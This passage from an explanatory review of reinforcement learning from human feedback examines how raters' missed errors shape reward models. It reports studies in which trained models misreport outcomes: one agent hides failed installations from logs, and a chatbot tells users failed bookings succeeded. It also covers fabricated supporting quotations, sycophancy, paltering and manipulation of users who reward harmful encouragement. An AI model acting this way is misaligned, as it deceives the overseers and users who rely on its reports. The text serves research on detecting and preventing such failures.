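There is a good case that missed errors do little harm. In many pairs, one response ignores the instructions, refuses a reasonable request or is plainly confused, so a rater can choose correctly without checking any facts. Many missed errors are in the less appealing response and don't change which response wins. Errors in both responses may cancel out. The remaining label errors are mostly noise, which a large dataset can average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a similar view, that inconsistent judgements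 are minor deviations and existing methods already work well, but objects that some inconsistencies depend systematically on the conditions of the task.

Shen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the optimistic view. They trained four kinds of reward model on four datasets after randomly flipping 30% of the labels. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. With more labels flipped, the models became less confident and their predictions moved towards 50%, but they didn't start to prefer the wrong responses.

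At the lower end of that range, a reward model that was originally right 70% of the time would keep 79% of that accuracy and be right only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the models did considerably better than this.

Label noise seems to do less harm when the differences between responses are obvious. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on increasingly noisy labels and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Average accuracy was 84% with the original labels and 53% with completely random ones. In the safety category, however, accuracy stayed between 74% and 90% until the labels were completely random. The paper suggests that safety preferences give a clearer signal.

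*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), however, cites evidence that Bradley–Terry models degrade when more than 10% of labels are wrong. In its own experiments, which trained AI systems on preferences between sequences of actions, some existing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets as the share of wrong labels rose to 20%. These tasks are quite different from judging text, but the results show that robustness to wrong labels isn't guaranteed.

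A reward model can also lose much of its signal with little change in accuracy, because accuracy counts only which response gets the higher score. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with different shares of randomly flipped labels. Flipping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved with about 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula for random flips predicts a similar drop in the reward gap, from 2.20 to 1.22, when 90% of careful raters prefer A and 16% of the labels are flipped.

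Wu also chose which 30% of labels to flip. The reward models kept most of their signal when the flips affected the pairs with the clearest differences. When the flips affected the closest pairs, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were randomly wrong (44%). Embedded errors may well do most of their damage in close pairs, where both responses look good and a single false detail should decide the choice, but Wu did not check whether the close pairs contained such errors.

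The scores also depended more on length when the labels were noisier, with the correlation between a response's length and its reward rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. A reward model seems to rely more on easily detected features when the labels contain less information about quality.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models can rely on such features more than people do. In a sample of training data, when only one of two responses used a structured format such as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models tested chose the more structured version of a response 89.5% of the time. These figures come from different pairs of responses, and people also liked structure in the test pairs, so the comparison overstates the difference. The models differed from people much more on jargon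 and vagueness, disagreeing with the majority more than half the time.

A reward model may also draw on information that isn't in the raters' labels, because developers usually build it from a language model trained on a lot of text about Apollo 11. If raters penalize the errors they notice, the reward model might learn to score falsehoods lower in general, and so score the Houston response lower too. This is perhaps the best reason for optimism. But training also rewards the model for predicting choices in which raters missed an error, so a model that fits the labels more closely may also reproduce the raters' mistakes more closely.

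Tests with planted errors could overstate how well reward models detect errors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared ordinary inaccurate responses with responses from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. The ordinary errors were harder for the reward models to detect.

### When a few strong preferences outweigh many weak ones

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when biased comparisons lead to a biased reward. They study sycophancy, which is agreeing with users even when they are wrong, but much of their reasoning also applies to embedded errors. Only comparisons between a response with the flaw and one without it can directly change how responses with the flaw are rewarded relative to those without it.

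The average log-odds of the raters' preferences matter in those comparisons, not just which side wins more often. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds equal the reward gap between two responses, and they grow quickly as a preference approaches certainty. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs, raters miss the error and 55% prefer the faulty response. The log-odds of preferring the correct response are −0.20 in each of those pairs. In the tenth pair, everyone notices the error and 95% prefer the correct response, so the log-odds are +2.94. The average is +0.11, so correct responses still get a higher reward on average, even though most raters preferred the faulty response in nine of the ten pairs.

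This offers only a little protection when raters occasionally catch a glaring error. If 60% prefer the faulty response in the nine pairs, the average falls to −0.07, which favors the faulty responses. The calculation also assumes that the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, which real models can't.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for such a bias in public reward models. For each question in which the user stated a false belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Missed errors are only one possible cause, since raters may also prefer agreeable responses when they know the user is wrong.

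### What noise correction can repair

If developers know the rate of random flips, they can undo its average effect. Reversing the earlier formula gives

p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e),

so an observed preference of 74% with 20% flips becomes 90% again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a version for direct preference optimisation:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e).

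The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The textbook suggests that flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real datasets. At a flip rate of 50%, the denominator is zero and the model can't learn anything.

Applying this correction to systematic misses can make the labels less accurate. If only 45% of raters prefer the correct Apollo response and the developer assumes that 20% of labels are random flips, the correction lowers that figure to 42%. This happens because the correction moves every preference further from 50%, including those that already favor the wrong response.

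Newer methods let the error rate vary between pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance that each pair's label was flipped. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each label as correct, flipped or close to a tie, and uses the preferences of the model being trained to estimate which is most likely. It had the highest average win rate of the methods compared, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. But if the model has already learned to favour polished responses, PLC-DPO will probably treat a label for the Houston response as correct.

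Developers can also clean the data before training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preference harmed the reward model, and that flipping their labels improved its results. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods. One of the best removed a pair when most of six public reward models disagreed with its label. The table shows the scores a separate reward model gave to responses from language models trained on each version of the data.

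| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect pairs helped on all four datasets, while flipping their labels helped on only one. This makes sense if the judges are often wrong, because flipping a correct label adds an error, while removing it only loses data. The scores came from a reward model, which may miss the same errors as the judges, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean the trained models made fewer factual errors.

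Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, explain why noisy labels alone are usually not enough to find the error rate for each item. They consider raters who mark single responses as good or bad. Suppose raters approve 70% of a certain kind of response. The labels would look the same if 70% were good and the raters made no mistakes, or if only 40% were good and the raters approved all of those and half of the bad ones.

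CleanRM therefore needs a small set of labels known to be right. It matches noisy examples with similar clean ones, estimates how often raters make each kind of mistake, and corrects the reward model's training accordingly. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, it beat other methods for handling noisy labels. Embedded errors could be difficult for it because it relies on similarity. The Apollo response with Houston in it differs from a correct version by one word, so CleanRM might treat the two as almost the same.

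The correction also requires raters to approve good responses more often than bad ones, which means the chance of rejecting a good response and the chance of approving a bad one must add up to less than 1. If raters approve 80% of correct responses and 85% of polished but faulty ones, those chances are 0.20 and 0.85, which add up to 1.05, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Pan and colleagues suggest getting the clean labels from expert audits or repeated ratings of the same item. Repeated rating would catch careless clicks, but if raters miss the same errors, it would mostly reproduce the wrong label. At least some of the clean labels therefore need to come from people who have checked the claims.

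## Does training on such feedback teach models to produce errors that people miss?

Training on human feedback probably leaves a model with errors that are harder to notice, because the errors raters catch disappear faster than the ones they overlook. The size of this effect in practice is much less certain. The main experiment that measured it with people had serious design problems, and the clearest real-world cases come from companies that trained on users' reactions, which differ from the judgements of paid raters.

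### Why overlooked errors survive training

None of this requires a model to be trying to mislead anyone. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, and if raters never noticed errors like the Houston one, those errors may not have lowered the score.

With the penalty τ from the training formula, the ideal outcome of training has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / τ).

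The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. A smaller τ lets the rewards change the model more.

Suppose 60% of a model's responses are correct, 20% have an obvious error that every rater notices, and 20% have an embedded error that a third of raters notice. Using the rewards from the previous section's example, a correct response scores 2.94 higher than one with an obvious error. Compared with a response that has an embedded error, it scores 0.34 higher if the one with the embedded error is slightly better written, but 0.20 lower if that one is much better written.

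| | Correct | Obvious error | Embedded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Faulty response slightly better written, τ = 1 | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Faulty response slightly better written, τ = 0.25 | 92% | almost 0% | 8% |
| Faulty response much better written, τ = 1 | 70% | 1% | 29% |
| Faulty response much better written, τ = 0.25 | 57% | almost 0% | 43% |

In the second row, training has halved the share of faulty responses, so the model is better. But 93% of the remaining errors are embedded ones, up from 50%, so the raters' overall detection rate falls from 67% to 38% even though they read as carefully as before. A falling detection rate therefore doesn't show that training made the model worse.

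The last two rows are more worrying. Here embedded errors become more common, and a stronger push towards high rewards makes the problem worse.

Shapira and colleagues proved more generally that training makes a flaw more common exactly when responses with the flaw have a higher average value of exp(reward / τ) than responses without it. When τ is small, the highest rewards dominate that average, so a few flawed responses with very high rewards can make the flaw more common even if flawed responses usually get low rewards. If the model almost never makes a certain error, training will usually change that error's frequency very little.

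They tested the idea on sycophancy by generating several responses to each question and having a reward model pick the best. Choosing from more candidates increased agreement with the user's mistake on questions where agreeing scored higher on average, and reduced it on the others. So the same procedure can make a flaw more or less common, depending on whether the reward model favors it.

Reward over-optimisation occurs when training raises the reward while the quality it is supposed to measure stalls or falls. Wu found an extreme case with a reward model trained on labels half of which had been corrupted. When it chose the best of several responses, its choices were no better than random ones. Yet the scores of the chosen responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only the scores would have thought the responses were improving.

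Rewarding a model for its reasoning can cause a similar problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists cases where the reward model rates every step of a derivation as plausible, although the derivation as a whole is invalid.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when evaluators can't see everything an AI system did. In their model, an evaluator sees a record of events, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers whichever record suggests the better outcome. Ordinary feedback training assumes the evaluator saw everything, so with enough comparisons it learns how good the outcomes look to the evaluator and trains the system to maximise that.

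Two kinds of mistake are possible for any outcome:

overestimation = apparent value − true value, if the outcome looks better than it is (otherwise 0)

underestimation = true value − apparent value, if the outcome looks worse than it is (otherwise 0)

Lang and colleagues then define two failures by comparing the trained system with an optimal one. In *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator overestimates the trained system's results by more, on average, than the optimal system's, and the trained system's results also look better. In *overjustification*, the evaluator underestimates the trained system's results by less, but those results are worse because the system gave up too much to make a good impression. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the two have no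 time left to plan the next steps.

In one of their examples of deceptive inflation, an AI agent has to install some software. It can install the software normally, install it with the error messages hidden from the log, or skip the installation. If the log contains nothing about the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

The following numbers are invented. The installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −3, a hidden failure −4 and skipping 0. A trusting evaluator who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, while a suspicious one puts it at 90%.

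| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value to a trusting evaluator | Apparent value to a suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.4 | −3.6 |

Feedback from the trusting evaluator trains the agent to hide its errors, while feedback from the suspicious one trains it to show them, which is the best option here. But suspicion has a bad effect in another of Lang and colleagues' examples, where a successful installation produces no message by default. An evaluator who suspects that the agent skipped the work will end up rewarding long logs that nobody wants to read.

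Their main theorem is that if training on such feedback leads away from the truly best behaviour, the result must be deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The apparent value minus the true value always equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Moving from the best behaviour to the best-looking behaviour raises the apparent value and lowers the true one, so the difference grows, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall.

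More comparisons don't necessarily help. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so no amount of feedback can reveal how much the evaluator would mind the hiding.

"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator and doesn't require intention. The theory only partly fits embedded errors. It fits skipped checks well, because a source the rater never opens is effectively hidden, but it fits the Houston error less well, because the word is on the screen. Treating whatever the rater noticed as the record would violate the theorem's assumption that the same events always produce the same record, since some raters notice Houston and others don't.

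### Testing people before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how often people accepted a model's wrong answers on two tasks before and after the model's feedback training.

For the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages came from the QuALITY dataset and averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage but had only three minutes.

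For the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, a dataset with an average of 34 tests per problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators on both tasks earned more for correct judgements. On the reading task, they received $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

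The researchers trained models with three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from human judgements of answers and arguments about such passages.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models.
- For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so a program got the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and this reward matched their judgements almost as well as they matched one another's.

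| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's abstract lists increases in false acceptance of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These figures are percentage points; in relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often on both tasks. The share of correct outputs hardly changed, although evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs overall.

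The acceptance figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Without this restriction, the trained model's errors could look subtler simply because training had corrected the obvious ones, as in the invented example with three kinds of response. Because the evaluators judged wrong answers to the same questions, the difference in acceptance must come from how the model presented those answers.

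Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result either. Evaluators also put in at least as much effort with the trained model. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

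Wen and colleagues then compared the model's arguments for wrong answers before and after training. Before training, they were often irrelevant, and some began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model made up quotations full of economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

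The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but evaluators could easily find its mistake. Training would be expected to favor faulty programs that pass simple tests, because the reward came from such tests and evaluators also wrote simple ones.

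The researchers also trained models by rewarding output that was actually correct. These models got more answers right, and false acceptance rose far less. That suggests the imperfect reward caused most of the effect.

The experiment provides little evidence about knowledge neglect. Evaluators couldn't know the contents of a passage they had no time to read, so the reading task mostly involved skipped checks under time pressure. The faulty programs are also closer to embedded errors than the wrong answers in the reading task, because an argument for the wrong option may be wrong from start to finish.

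### Problems with the experiment

Three other researchers set out to build on this work, checked its code and published a re-examination. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary feedback training leads models to do so.

The biggest problem was on the reading task, where the models lacked information they needed. Neither reward model saw the passage during training, so neither could check whether an answer was right. The model being trained saw only about the first 482 tokens of the passage. The re-examiners had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of them did not contain enough information to settle the question.

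A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly. It can only guess and then argue well for its guess, and the reward can't penalise it for guessing wrong. When researchers re-examining the work repeated the original training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

A table in the appendix of Wen and colleagues' paper lists the inputs without the missing passage, so the re-examination's claim that the paper never mentions the omission isn't quite right. But a reader could easily miss this detail, and the main text doesn't discuss what the omission means for the results.

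The re-examiners then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. They also ran a version with Llama 3.1 and the changed prompts but without the full passages.

| Set-up | Accuracy after training | Did the reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 50% (from about 52%) | Yes |
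| Newer model and prompts, passages still missing | close to guessing | No |
| Newer model and prompts, full passages | about 72% (from about 49%) | No |

Comparing the last two rows shows that the full passages produced most of the gain in accuracy. In the middle row, accuracy had already stopped falling as the reward rose, so that change must have come from the newer model or the new prompts. The researchers didn't have the computing budget to find out which. Either way, the original fall in accuracy seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

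The re-examination also has large gaps. It tested only the reading task with the general reward model, and it didn't repeat the human study. After the corrected training, the model still got about 28% of questions wrong, and nobody checked whether people found those wrong answers more convincing than before. They may well have, since accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to notice, as the invented example showed.

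The programming task had milder problems. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs couldn't exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But the researchers who re-examined the work said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on this task.

### The reply, and what survives

The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately. A hurried rater can't check every argument against a long article, so a reward model without the article imitates the flawed supervision they wanted to study. They had not prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They also said that training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have to do this.

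The re-examiners answered part of this in advance. In the earlier study that the team was following, human judges also worked without the full story, but some watched two AI systems debate the answer, and a tool marked which quotations really came from the text. The reward model had no such help.

The reply reasonably defends using a flawed reward model, although a rater with three minutes can still check some things, so a reward model that can check nothing is closer to a worst case. It is a much weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the model being trained, because a rater's lack of time doesn't stop the model from finding the right answer. In real training, a model can often get a high reward by being correct, and the experiment largely removed that option from the reading task.

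Evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, so feedback training can make errors more convincing when the reward can't detect them and the model has little chance of being right. But the 24-point increase isn't a good estimate of what happens in normal training. The 18-point increase on the programming task is more reliable, but it comes from ten evaluators, one small model and a reward based on only two easy tests.

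A better experiment would train a current model with full information and then repeat the human study, comparing wrong answers to the same questions before and after training. None of the 2025 or 2026 studies described here has done this with paid raters.

### Confident wording

Feedback training could also make errors harder to notice by changing a model's tone. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the most assertive responses. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and ratings of overall quality, so a reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn to favour confident wording. This could happen even if assertiveness doesn't cause the higher ratings, because good responses may sound more confident.

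When they compared models at the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than the others, and Command 52B sounded less assertive. Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may have raised its assertiveness more than its quality.

Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. The two models differ in size, maker and training data. Command had also been fine-tuned on human preference scores, so the researchers compared two ways of using human preferences, which doesn't show what happens without them. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, which makes Command. The comparison does show that a model can get good ratings with answers that sound less confident.

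### Training on users' approval

Companies can also train models on chatbot users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. Users may miss more errors than paid raters do, because they usually have no instructions to check facts and often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that people rating responses to their own questions will also reward agreement more than independent raters do, since a user with a false belief may prefer the response that shares it.

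The best-known case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

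The users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time. This case shows that a model can please the people who rate it while getting worse in a way that they don't report. But the case concerns flattery and agreement, and OpenAI didn't measure whether false details became more common.

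Other developers have seen similar effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "Love Reactions" from its users. In the version trained most aggressively for these reactions, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!". *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots already in public use, found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, and rarely reward a clarifying question. The developers decided not to use predictions of users' reactions as a direct training reward, and now use them only as one extra score when ranking candidate responses.

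These quirks were easy to find because anyone can count the word "bye". If users had rewarded plausible false details in the same way, the developers would have had to check the facts to find them.

Experiments with simulated users have produced more serious behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 model on approval from users played by other language models. In one task, the chatbot tried to make a booking, such as a flight, with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when told of an error. During training, the chatbot began telling them the booking had succeeded, much like Lang and colleagues' agent hiding a failed installation.

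In another task, simulated users sought encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for giving it, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while responding properly to the rest. After training, the models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers also tried using AI judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. The same selection probably explains this, because the filter removes only the problematic conversations that the judge detects, and the model still trains on the rest.

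Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Their results therefore show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real users give it.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether the trained model's misleading statements do more damage. The researchers studied shopping assistants based on small Llama models, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The buyer could see only the prices and asked the assistant about a particular feature. The researchers controlled whether the assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, told that it lacked the feature, or not told either way.

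| What the assistant's information said | Assistant claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training seems to have changed what the models claimed about the products more than what they could work out about them. The researchers estimated what a model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims depended less on those estimates after training.

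The assistants also used more *paltering*, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Before training, paltering and unsupported claims harmed buyers about equally. After training, the estimated harm from each case of paltering nearly doubled, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. Paltering is presumably hard to notice, like the omissions in the physicians' drafts.

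However, the shop was artificial, and the effects were much smaller in two other sets of tests. A language model did most of the labelling, and people who labelled examples for comparison often disagreed about what counted as misleading. Liang and colleagues also measured how much worse the buyers' choices became, not whether the buyers noticed anything wrong.

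## Can the rating task be changed so that raters catch more?

Several changes to the task help raters catch more errors without advice from an AI. In real rating work, the evidence is strongest for marking errors before giving a score and for having someone read the text a second time. Both take time, and raters who look harder for errors also tend to mark more correct text as wrong.

### Judging one claim at a time

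Baker and Wagner's readers only had to underline false statements, and they caught most of them. A rater who weighs accuracy, tone and structure together has a harder job. In *FLAWS*, a set of research papers with planted errors for testing AI models, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that people who judge several criteria at once may judge each one less well.

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have faced this problem for years. Annotators who give a translation a single score tend to reward text that reads well, even when it changes the meaning. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark every error before giving a score from 0 to 100. They compared the results with those of trained experts who had classified each error in the same English–German translations. Scores given after marking errors put 95% of the pairs of translation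 systems in the same order as the experts did, and scores given without marking did clearly worse. One of the "systems" was a human translator, whom the experts ranked first. The annotators who only gave scores put the human in the second group, possibly because they reacted more to style.

Marking seems to help partly by preparing annotators to give better scores. When Kocmi and colleagues calculated scores from the marks alone, the resulting ranking was less accurate than the ranking based on the scores annotators gave after marking.

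For chatbot responses, marking also changes what a model can learn. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave workers a response and some reference passages and asked them to mark irrelevant parts, false or unverifiable statements and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of fault, then combined them:

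total reward = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × factual accuracy + w₃ × completeness.

The accuracy model scores every sentence. If a worker marked the sentence about Houston, training would penalise that sentence and leave the rest of the Apollo response alone. The developer also chooses the weights, so a rater's preference for clear structure can't outweigh a falsehood unnoticed. Models trained this way made fewer errors of each type than models trained on ordinary preferences.

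Wu and colleagues report that both kinds of feedback took about six minutes per question. In that time, workers giving preferences compared four responses, while those marking faults read one and wrote a corrected version. The detailed feedback therefore took about four times as long per response.

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found a much smaller increase in rating time. Their annotators read two long responses alongside a source document, marked passages they liked or disliked, and gave reasons. This took 455 seconds, compared with 419 for only choosing the better response. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained on pairs of versions that differed by a single edit. If an annotator had marked "Houston" as an error, one version would contain "Houston" and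 the next "Florida", with nearly everything else the same, so good writing couldn't mask the error during training.

In comparisons by human judges, the model trained on these edits scored 169 Elo points higher than one trained on ordinary preferences. On the usual Elo scale, that is a win rate of about 73%, although the estimate is very uncertain. Errors that nobody marks still get through, and the result doesn't show whether marking helped annotators notice more of them, because the researchers didn't plant any errors.

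Marking mostly helps with knowledge neglect, because it makes the rater stop at each claim. It also reduces skipped checks if the rater has a source to compare with, but it does little for a knowledge gap. Kasner and colleagues point out that marking can't easily catch omissions either, since there is no wrong passage to mark. The physicians who overlooked missing warnings in their drafts would have needed a separate question about what the reply left out.

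False alarms also add up when a rater makes many small judgements. Suppose a correct response contains 30 claims, and the rater wrongly marks 5% of them on average. The chance of at least one false mark is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If the rate is only 1%, the chance is still 26%. A company that rejects every marked response would throw away many good ones, so someone needs to check the marks.

### Judging each step of an argument

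*Process supervision* applies the same idea to reasoning. Raters judge each step of a solution, and the reward model learns from those judgements instead of from the final answer alone. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on solutions to mathematics problems. They then used reward models to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The reward model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

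This is good evidence that step labels are useful for training, but weaker evidence that people catch more errors when they label steps. The comparison was with an automatic check of the final answer, not with people rating whole solutions.

When choosing solutions to label, Lightman and colleagues also favoured ones that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so each of these had to contain at least one mistake. This gave the labellers plenty of errors to find, and the laboratory studies suggest that people are more watchful when errors are common.

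Judging each step separately should reduce knowledge neglect in long arguments, where a plausible conclusion can keep raters from noticing a bad step. But a rater who doesn't understand orbital mechanics can't judge a single step about it any better than a whole page. Raters may also approve every step of an argument that leaves out a necessary case, so they still need to judge the argument as a whole.

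### Planting errors

People miss rare things more often than common ones, in visual searches as well as in reading. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners search baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

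The effect also appears in professional work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, where cancer is rare, over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Because the images were the same, this comparison is close to a fair test of the effect of rarity. Nobody has yet run such a test on raters.

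Companies could make errors more common by planting some in the responses that raters see. Raters would then probably raise more false alarms. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that people wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, though they could still tell images with a target from those without about as well.

The made-up rater from earlier caught 50% of errors and wrongly marked 10% of correct responses. In the standard model of such decisions, each response looks suspicious to some degree, and the rater marks those above a threshold. If planted errors make the rater lower the threshold enough to catch 70% of errors, the rater will also wrongly mark about 22% of correct responses. Among 200 responses, 10 of which contain real errors, the rater would then catch 7 errors instead of 5, but wrongly mark about 43 correct responses instead of 19.

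That may be a good trade if someone else checks the marks, but a bad one if every mark lowers a response's reward. The company may not need to plant many errors all the time. In the 2007 experiments, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a better threshold afterwards, when targets were rare and they got no feedback. The company can easily give raters feedback on planted errors because it knows where they are.

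Planted errors should mainly help with knowledge neglect and skipped checks, because they give raters a reason to be suspicious, but they can't give raters knowledge they lack.

They also let a company measure its raters' detection rate, which preference data can't reveal. If planted and natural errors are equally hard to find, then

estimated natural errors = natural errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found).

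Suppose raters find 12 of 20 planted errors and 30 natural ones. The estimated total is 30 × 20/12 = 50 natural errors, so about 20 remain unfound. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 200 planted and 120 found, the range narrows to 53–67%.

It is harder to make planted errors as difficult to spot as natural ones than to plant enough of them. OpenAI's contractors deliberately chose bugs that a model had missed, but someone less careful might plant errors that anyone would notice. A company would also have to keep planted errors out of its training data and tell raters afterwards which claims were false, because people can come to believe false claims they have read.

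Medical journals have used planted errors to test peer reviewers. Schroter and colleagues published a trial in 2008 in which 607 reviewers for the BMJ received three papers, each with nine major errors inserted. The reviewers reported an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training between papers, but it made little difference.

These reviewers had relevant expertise and far more time than a typical rater, but they still reported less than a third of the errors. Some may have noticed more than they reported, since a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the rest. Raters can also stop early once one response seems clearly better, which is another reason to ask them to list every error and not just pick the better response.

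### A second reading

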